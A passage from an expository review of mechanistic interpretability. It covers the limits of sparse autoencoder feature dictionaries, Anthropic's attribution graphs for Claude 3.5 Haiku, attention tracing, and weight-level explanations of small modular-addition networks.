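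They also trained new dictionaries on each part of one dictionary's error. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, though it may well contain some.

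The remainder seems to affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put each part of the error back into the running model, both parts reduced the damage to its predictions roughly in proportion to their size, whereas noise that the model ignores should be harmless to leave out. There is some support for treating the remainder as noise in an earlier study by Gao and colleagues, which also found a floor. On random Gaussian data, the error hardly falls as dictionaries grow, so a noise-like component in the activations would produce a floor.

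Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower and more careful search for the best latents cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of dictionaries for earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error.

"Nonlinear" here means only that one matrix failed to predict this part of the error. This part may include both the autoencoder's own mistakes and real structure in the activations, and the method can't fully separate them. Adding the predicted error to the reconstruction makes it more accurate but doesn't by itself explain anything, because the prediction comes from a dense matrix of millions of numbers and gives the reader no new dictionary entry to interpret.

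### Newer dictionaries

These results are from 2024, and researchers have since trained dictionaries for newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, He, Wang and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. They judge that the dictionaries rebuild the activations reasonably well in most places.

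Allowing more active latents barely changed the share of variance explained, but it generally brought the model's performance closer to normal, so explained variance doesn't track behaviour closely in these dictionaries either. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionary preserved performance less consistently than the smaller one at the same L0. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary broke stable features into less consistent pieces. Their measures don't separate linear from nonlinear error, so they don't show whether the floor in the Gemma dictionaries has moved, and they give no evidence that newer dictionaries have become complete.

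### Bigger dictionaries have different entries

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the latents are the model's own units. If they are, a larger dictionary should contain all the features found in a smaller one, though it might also add features that the smaller one had no room for.

Researchers often see feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, Leask and colleagues cite a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. This might be harmless, because the larger dictionary might just describe the same thing in more detail.

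Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304, to test whether larger dictionaries only add detail. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents lowered the error, which means they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others raised it because the combined dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Adding all the latents that carried new information reduced the squared error by about 10%, according to Shi and colleagues, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

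Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary latents at once. The training penalty can explain this. Suppose a network represents colour and shape by separate perpendicular directions, with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, and a blue square activates two of them with strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one, with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same and the code is sparser, even though the network never had a unit for "blue square".

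Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein split into pieces for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. In one test, 2,304 of these pieces explained about 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions, with roughly four pieces per direction. This is decent evidence that many latents aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that the pieces are the model's units. The second autoencoder decomposes the dictionary's directions, and the researchers didn't test in this experiment how changing the pieces affects GPT-2.

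Random initialisation mattered less in their experiments. When they trained two dictionaries of the same size from different starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Agreement between runs of the same size is therefore weak evidence that the size was right.

Splitting can happen even when the data contains no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe data that Makelov and colleagues generated from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better than the best possible dictionary of two latents on the combined measure of reconstruction and sparsity. Anyone who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the data had hundreds of features.

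A related fault, absorption, keeps a latent off in cases where it should activate. Because the word "short" always begins with S, a dictionary can activate fewer latents by building that property into the latent for "short" and leaving the general S latent off. In a model from the Gemma 2 family, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. Someone relying on the label "begins with S" would wrongly predict that the latent activates on "short", and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

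### The wrong number of active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0, the number of active latents, has a correct value and that using a different one corrupts the dictionary. Researchers generally treat L0 as a free choice between better reconstruction, with more active latents, and a simpler code, with fewer. The paper uses artificial activations made from 50 known, perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. Some features tended to occur together, and others tended to exclude each other.

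A dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed features, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. A dictionary that can use only five latents has to drop about six active features. It can partly compensate by adding to each latent a little of the features that usually accompany its own, and subtracting a little of those that usually don't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could therefore include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

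The training objective rewards this mixing. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by squared error, as is usual, would throw out the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts there moves away from it. Starting with too many active latents and gradually reducing the number worked, but starting with too few and raising the number left many features wrong.

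Nobody knows the true L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the value at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, since directions that mix the same features resemble one another. This method found the right value in their artificial data. In a Gemma 2 model, its choice matched the value at which small sets of latents best detected named concepts. They conclude that most commonly used dictionaries are too sparse.

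Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of the unexplained error fell as L0 rose, so some of the apparent floor may come from the sparsity setting. But raising L0 until the error looks small isn't a safe remedy, because too many active latents also produce mixtures.

### When the true features can be recovered

Recovering features from activations involves two problems, and the easier one is working out which features are active when their directions are already known. Even this can be impossible. For example, three feature vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so an activation with all three features fully on is identical to one with all three off. If at most two features are ever on together, each combination gives a different vector. More generally, when no more than k of d features are active at once and the directions satisfy certain conditions,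 about k log(d/k) dimensions are enough to recover all the values exactly.

A sparse autoencoder must also find the directions, which is harder. Shi and colleagues review proofs that this is possible under particular assumptions. One proof requires an experimenter who can freely choose the inputs to a function of known general form and observe its output. Another applies to a modified sparse autoencoder and assumes a specific model of how the activations arise. However, according to one analysis, the best solutions of standard sparse autoencoders match the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. To apply any of the proofs to a language model, researchers would have to show that the model meets the proof's assumptions, or nearly does.

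Two assumptions behind feature dictionaries look doubtful. A dictionary represents each feature as a single direction, but researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions. It also represents activations as sparse sums of features, but Engels and colleagues suspect that activations have a dense component.

A dictionary can explain much of the variance in its data without recovering the features that generated it. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Results were better with other designs and when some features were much more frequent than others. Random directions may also be harder to find than those in a trained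 network. But the true features of a language model are unknown, so explaining 67% of the variance in its activity could look like progress even if the dictionary had recovered almost none of them.

Board games provide a more realistic test, since the position on the board is known. For a transformer trained on chess moves, simple classifiers, each trained to detect one property of the board, scored 0.98 on a measure of detection quality, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48. The activations contained the information, but no single latent in the dictionaries captured much of it.

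### Useful without being complete

Defenders of dictionaries can accept most of this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the network stored some of its computation in another form. Leask and colleagues also think dictionaries may remain useful, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

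Shi and colleagues describe a good example of such use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender always predicted profession. They identified 67 latents that influenced the classifier, and a person examined them and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off the same number of random latents had no effect. The person needed to know what the classifier was for, but didn't need a complete list of the model's features.

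Feature dictionaries have had mixed results in practice. A plain logistic regression on the activations was better on average than classifiers built from latents at detecting concepts the researcher could name in advance, including when data were scarce or badly labelled. A dictionary's more distinctive advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

Of the four demands, dictionaries best meet coverage. They apply to any text, although each one describes only one place in the network and does worse on some tokens. A dictionary can contain a huge number of latents, up to 33.5 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, but a reader needs only the few dozen or few hundred that are active on a given token. Dictionaries only partly reproduce the model's output. How well they predict the effect of changes is harder to judge. Editing a latent often has the effect its label suggests, but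 the labels don't always match the variables the model uses. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, the position signal that Wang and colleagues had found was spread over at least ten latents, most of which responded to separate and seemingly arbitrary sets of prompts.

The defence is convincing as a case for using dictionaries, but it gives up the claim that they list everything the network represents.

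### What a list of features leaves out

Even if a researcher had that list, with every true feature and no error, it would describe what the network represents but not how the network computes it. The layer with four weights from the beginning is an example. Its features were (1, 1) and (1, −1), and it tripled the first and passed on the second unchanged. A different layer, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), triples the second and passes on the first unchanged. The inputs to both layers have the same features, and so do the outputs, so a dictionary of directions could be identical for the two layers even though they do different things.

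Theoretical results suggest that the missing part is large. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose proofs Shi and colleagues review, compared storing yes-or-no features with computing them. When only a few features are active at once, storing N of them takes a number of dimensions proportional to log N. Computing N outputs, each of which says whether a particular pair of inputs is on, takes on the order of N log N bits of parameters if one architecture has to handle every ordering of the outputs. The result covers whole families of tasks, so a particular network may need far fewer bits. But it shows that a compact description of a computation's outputs can leave out most of the information needed to produce them.

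Researchers can record which latents are active before and after a layer, but correlations between them don't establish which of the earlier latents the layer used. This is one motivation for transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, and for cross-layer transcoders, which extend the idea to several layers at once.

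## Graphs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to join features into circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic had released five months earlier. Both papers call the transcoder's latents "features".

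### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues train a single cross-layer transcoder to substitute for all of a model's MLPs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer L is therefore a sum:

ŷ_L = Σ W_k→L a_k, for k = 1 to L

Here a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_k→L contains the directions in which they write at layer L. Training penalises the squared error and the amount of feature activity, as with a sparse autoencoder.

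Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at layer 1.

To explain why a model produced a particular token on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues go through five steps:

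1. They substitute the transcoder for the MLPs.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the numbers by which it normalises the residual stream. They hold both fixed.
3. At every layer and position, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections are called error nodes.
4. They calculate the direct effect of each node on each later node.
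5. They prune the nodes and edges that matter least.

After the third step the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model, so it meets the first of the four demands, but only by construction. A transcoder with no features would also match, since the error nodes would then carry everything. The match holds only for this prompt, because the errors differ for every input.

The fourth step is simple because the earlier steps removed most of the nonlinearity. With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error nodes. Each contribution is the source's activation times a weight, so a source with activation 2 and weight 0.3 contributes 0.6. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them.

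Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person then sorts features with similar roles into groups, called supernodes, and draws a simplified diagram of those.

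### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step path through Texas and a memorised link that goes from Dallas to Austin directly. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Texas and "capital" together activate a group that promotes "Austin".

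They then tested the diagram on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals instead. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, Haiku continued with something other than a capital. In the most persuasive test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

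Some of these effects were almost bound to appear. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention patterns are fixed, testing one direct edge nearly repeats the calculation that produced it. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically, and only the effect on C is informative. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento. They also chose their groups and labels before running the tests, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

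### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, completeness and replacement, to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a later comparison of transcoder designs, describes the completeness score as local and the replacement score as global.

The completeness score is the average percentage of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output. For example, if a node receives 0.5 of its input from features, 0.2 from tokens and 0.3 from error nodes, its percentage is 70%.

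The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and runs through features, rather than starting at an error node. If a chain runs from a token to one feature, then to a second feature, then to the output, and each step supplies 80% of the next node's input while an error node supplies the other 20%, the completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With six such steps, completeness would still be 80%, but replacement would drop to about 26%.

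The published figures show the same pattern. An 18-layer research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the graph from separate transcoders for each layer. The graphs from separate transcoders have longer chains, which probably explains much of the gap. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

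The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Haiku was therefore harder to reproduce, even with three times as many features.

A stricter test omits the error nodes and computes attention from the transcoder's output, so errors at one layer carry into the next. In this test, the substitute for the 18-layer model had the same most likely token as the original on 50% of prompts, far short of the exact match that the error nodes provide. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may be higher on ordinary text, which has many easier tokens.

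A high score also doesn't guarantee a readable graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, which reach a perfect replacement score of 1.0 when all of them are included. Scores are therefore only worth comparing at a similar number of active nodes. With 10 to 100 active nodes per token, one published family of transcoders did better than the neurons, but another did not.

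Pruning lowers the scores too, because Ameisen and colleagues count whatever they prune as error. They give the figures for a prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams that most readers see, such as the one for Dallas and Austin, are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as those for "this is a math problem". The scores therefore describe only graphs that are too large to take in, and nobody has measured how complete the readable diagrams are as explanations.

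### Missing steps that do not lower the scores

The scores fall when error nodes supply much of the influence. A graph can also lack an important step without any error node taking its place.

The clearest case is attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph explains this with a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why attention heads attended to that word and not another, because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. The same gap appeared when Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

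Another problem is that the graphs show only active features. Haiku has features that promote a refusal to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the refusal features are inactive, so the graph omits part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". That works when a researcher already suspects what to compare, but nobody has a good way to search tens of millions of inactive features for the few whose inactivity affected the answer.

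The transcoder may also compute the right values in the wrong way. Bushnaq and colleagues note that such substitutes have much wider layers than the original and often different nonlinear units, so they can perform computations that the original architecture couldn't. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function, and would then fail on unfamiliar inputs. They give a likely example from the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, in which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph omits this exchange, so it is unfaithful to the model if the model really works that way.

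They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the substitute matches the model in the way it produces an output, and they measured it in two ways. First, they switched off individual features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was a decent 0.72. Second, they made the same change in the model and in its substitute, with error nodes and fixed attention in place, and compared the effects. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the changes and considerably worse on their size, so it seems that scale won't fix this problem.

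The Sacramento experiment could succeed despite these results because it was a coarse test. Researchers usually change the strength of whole groups of features at once, try several ranges of layers, keep the range with the largest effect, and check whether the output moves in the expected direction. The graph's predictions are much finer, covering every feature at every layer. The graphs only partly meet the requirement that a description stay right when someone changes the network, because their broad claims about groups of features hold up well but their details hold up poorly.

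### The share of prompts that worked

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They add that the number is hard to determine precisely, that the published cases are successes, and that even these cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, and they built the tool and chose the prompts themselves, so the rate for other users could be higher or lower.

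The graphs show some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, presumably because the transcoder had seen little text like it. The researchers could therefore see features related to refusal at the end but could not trace where they came from. Someone checking a model's safety would most want an explanation for unusual prompts like this one.

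Other failures come from the labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, though a true "say 'during'" feature would be. The features had split into narrower ones, as in the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied, so a mechanism found on one prompt may use different features on another.

### Why an attribution graph is not a computational graph

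Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an attribution graph would not be a full explanation even if it had no error nodes and all its labels were right. In their view, a full explanation is an algorithm that someone could run from start to finish and that is equivalent to the one in the network. It would take the form of a computational graph, in which every node comes with the rule for calculating it from earlier nodes. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the output from it without the original model. They say their own explanations, which are graphs of weight components, are incomplete for this reason.

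Two networks can have identical attribution graphs on one input but give different outputs on another. For example, one network might compute 3x and another 3|x|. At x = 2, both output 6 and have a slope of 3, so an edge calculated as activation times slope is 6 in each, and the attribution graphs are identical. At x = −2, the first outputs −6 and the second outputs 6.

Anthropic's graphs are a partial exception on the prompt for which they were made. Anyone with the full graph can add up the edges to get each feature's input, apply the threshold, and work out the output for that prompt. But the attention patterns, the normalisation and the errors all come from running the original model on it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the same kind of graph, states that the corrected substitute behaves like the original only on the given input. If one word of the prompt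 changes, a researcher has to run the model again to get new values. The version without error nodes runs on any prompt, but it uses the model's attention layers, and its top token matched the original model's only half the time.

Ameisen and colleagues agree that an ideal circuit would hold for all inputs, and tried to get closer to one. Part of the connection between two features is the same on every prompt, because it depends only on the direction one feature writes to and the direction the other reads from. But millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Many of the strongest connections they looked at made no sense. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together revealed more sensible ones, but this hides cases where one feature always keeps another inactive.

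They had more success with two-digit addition, where they could run all 10,000 problems and keep only the features that were active on at least ten. They could interpret most of the remaining connections. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku works out the last digit while others estimate the rough size of the sum, and the paths combine to give 95. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for a final 9 are suppressed, but Haiku answered 91. Even in this simple domain, they mislabelled some features at first. For example, they mistook a feature that detects "6 plus 9" for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

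### Tracing attention

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing account of attention. A head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions: the position that is looking (the query) and the position it might look at (the key). Leaving aside complications in some architectures, the score is qᵀWk, where q and k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If both streams are sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

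qᵀWk = Σ q_iᵀ W k_j, over all i and j

Researchers can then rank the pairs by size to see which ones drew the head's attention. The sums also include a constant and a reconstruction error on each side, so some of the score may be unexplained.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts instead. This effect required removing the features in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads compensate when some fail, much like the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2.

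In the question about the Second World War, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option with 1945. Kamath and colleagues changed Haiku's answer by weakening these features on that option and adding them to another. This largely supports the mechanism that was only a guess in the original paper.

For this repair, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at every layer, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Each edge then spans one layer, and they can calculate how much each head contributed to it. But the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also explains a head's scores better than its attention. Positions compete for attention, so a full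 explanation would include why the head did not attend to other positions, which researchers still have to investigate by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the method does not find units spread over several heads.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses the same problem with a different method. It splits attention scores into contributions from query and key features, and reports how much of the score those contributions don't account for. This remainder plays the same role for attention as the error nodes do for MLPs.

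### Replication on open models

Outsiders could not check the work on Haiku directly, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. On Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate these graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported replications on open models. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, they found the same path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, again with a shortcut beside it. In Llama 3.2 1B, features that mark the ends of clauses influenced how the model interpreted ambiguous sentences, and intervening on them changed its continuation. In GPT-2, a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" contained sensible features that promote larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task.

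They also compared designs on GPT-2 with 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than separate transcoders with about the same number of parameters, though not dramatically higher. Two other results are reasons to be cautious about relying on a single measure. Adding a direct linear connection to each separate transcoder lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score. Further training to match the model's output reduced the KL divergence but did not improve the replacement score either.

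Scores have continued to vary. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. One design in *Cross-Layer TopK* scored only 0.578 on replacement and 0.889 on completeness, and its best design beat a simpler one by 0.04 and 0.008 on the same measures. The scores depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active features, so these figures do not show a clear trend.

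The replication also confirmed some of the original limitations. Many graphs contained so many error nodes that the researchers could not follow the path they wanted to trace. Transcoders can also break up structures that span many features. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but the graphs for addition contain separate lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes x + y. To find the general method, researchers have so far had to compare many related prompts and work out by hand what the computations have in common.

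## Small arithmetic networks explained from their weights, with proofs

Researchers have read the weights of networks much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and found general methods for arithmetic in them. The best-known case is addition modulo p, where counting returns to 0 after p − 1, much as hours repeat on a clock. With p = 12, for example, 10 + 3 is 1. Each of the two inputs has only p possible values, so researchers can run the network on every possible pair, and they know the right answer for each.

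### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs for training and the rest for testing. The networks soon got every training pair right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to do well on the test pairs. Nanda and colleagues studied the weights partly to explain this delayed improvement, which researchers call grokking.

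They claim that the network treats numbers as angles:

1. The embedding matrix, which assigns each number its vector, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these waves into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The last matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c.
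4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Suppose p = 5 and k = 1, so that each number is 72° further round the circle than the last. To add 3 and 4, the network starts with angles of 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°, the angle for 2. The possible answers 0 to 4 then score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2, which is the correct remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

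With p = 113, a single frequency would barely work, because the right answer would score 1 and some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The main network uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

Both the weights and the activations support this account. The embedding has a sizeable component at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network makes significant use of five of these. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits is a sum of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each of the ten directions, the predicted wave explains 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations.

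Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt performance, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). A simple formula in one frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

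Nobody has evidence this good for the circuits in GPT-2 or Haiku. Still, the description Nanda and colleagues give is not exact, although their abstract says they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm". The five waves explain 95% of the variance in the logits, and the description has a lower loss than the network itself. They had also shown which waves go into the MLP and which come out, but had not explained how the neurons turn one into the other.

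### A second algorithm in similar networks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the architecture produces a different algorithm. They used p = 59 and called the method above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply waves from the two inputs, which a transformer can do by letting one input affect how much attention the other receives. When they fixed attention at a constant value, the network still learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but it then averaged the points for the two inputs, a method they called the Pizza.

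On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs (1, 3), (0, 4) and (5, 11) all add up to 4. The midpoint of each pair lies on the same line through the centre, the one through 2 and 8. The network can therefore work out the sum from the line on which the midpoint lies, and for this it needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. For one circle, the logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

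The first factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint, and the second is the Clock's logit. The first factor is the method's weakness, because numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre. This makes 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 look identical, even though the answers are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three.

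Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the two networks work differently. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They also compared how a slight change to each input's embedding affects a logit. A method that uses only the average should respond to both inputs the same way. The two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the network with ordinary attention.

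Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings between these two extremes and found a sharp boundary between Clock and Pizza that depended on attention strength and network width. Some networks may combine both methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict standard, as did 6% to 12% of transformers with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left those for later work, so they did not explain most of the networks they trained.

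A correct explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that was trained on the same task and gets every answer right. (A single network can also have several rival explanations, as tiny networks trained on the logical function XOR show.) *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm behind the varied solutions. This may well be useful, but an account general enough to cover both Clock and Pizza has to leave out whatever distinguishes them.

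### What the MLP does with the waves

Zhong and colleagues checked what the MLP does in a Pizza network by running it on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that this explains nothing about how the MLP works, because a table of outputs doesn't compress the MLP. They looked for a shorter description, again in networks with constant attention and p = 59.

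In their main network, nearly every neuron handles one dominant frequency. It receives a wave shifted by some angle φ, its ReLU cuts off the negative half, and it passes the result on to the logits with a shift of almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Yip and colleagues noticed that adding up such neurons approximates an integral. With θ = w(a + b) and γ = wc, it is

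∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ), for φ from −π to π

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under the curve. The right-hand side is ⅔ of the Clock's logit. The ReLU matters because the midpoint's angle is only half of w(a + b). Cutting off the bottom of a wave creates a component at twice its frequency, which gives the full angle.

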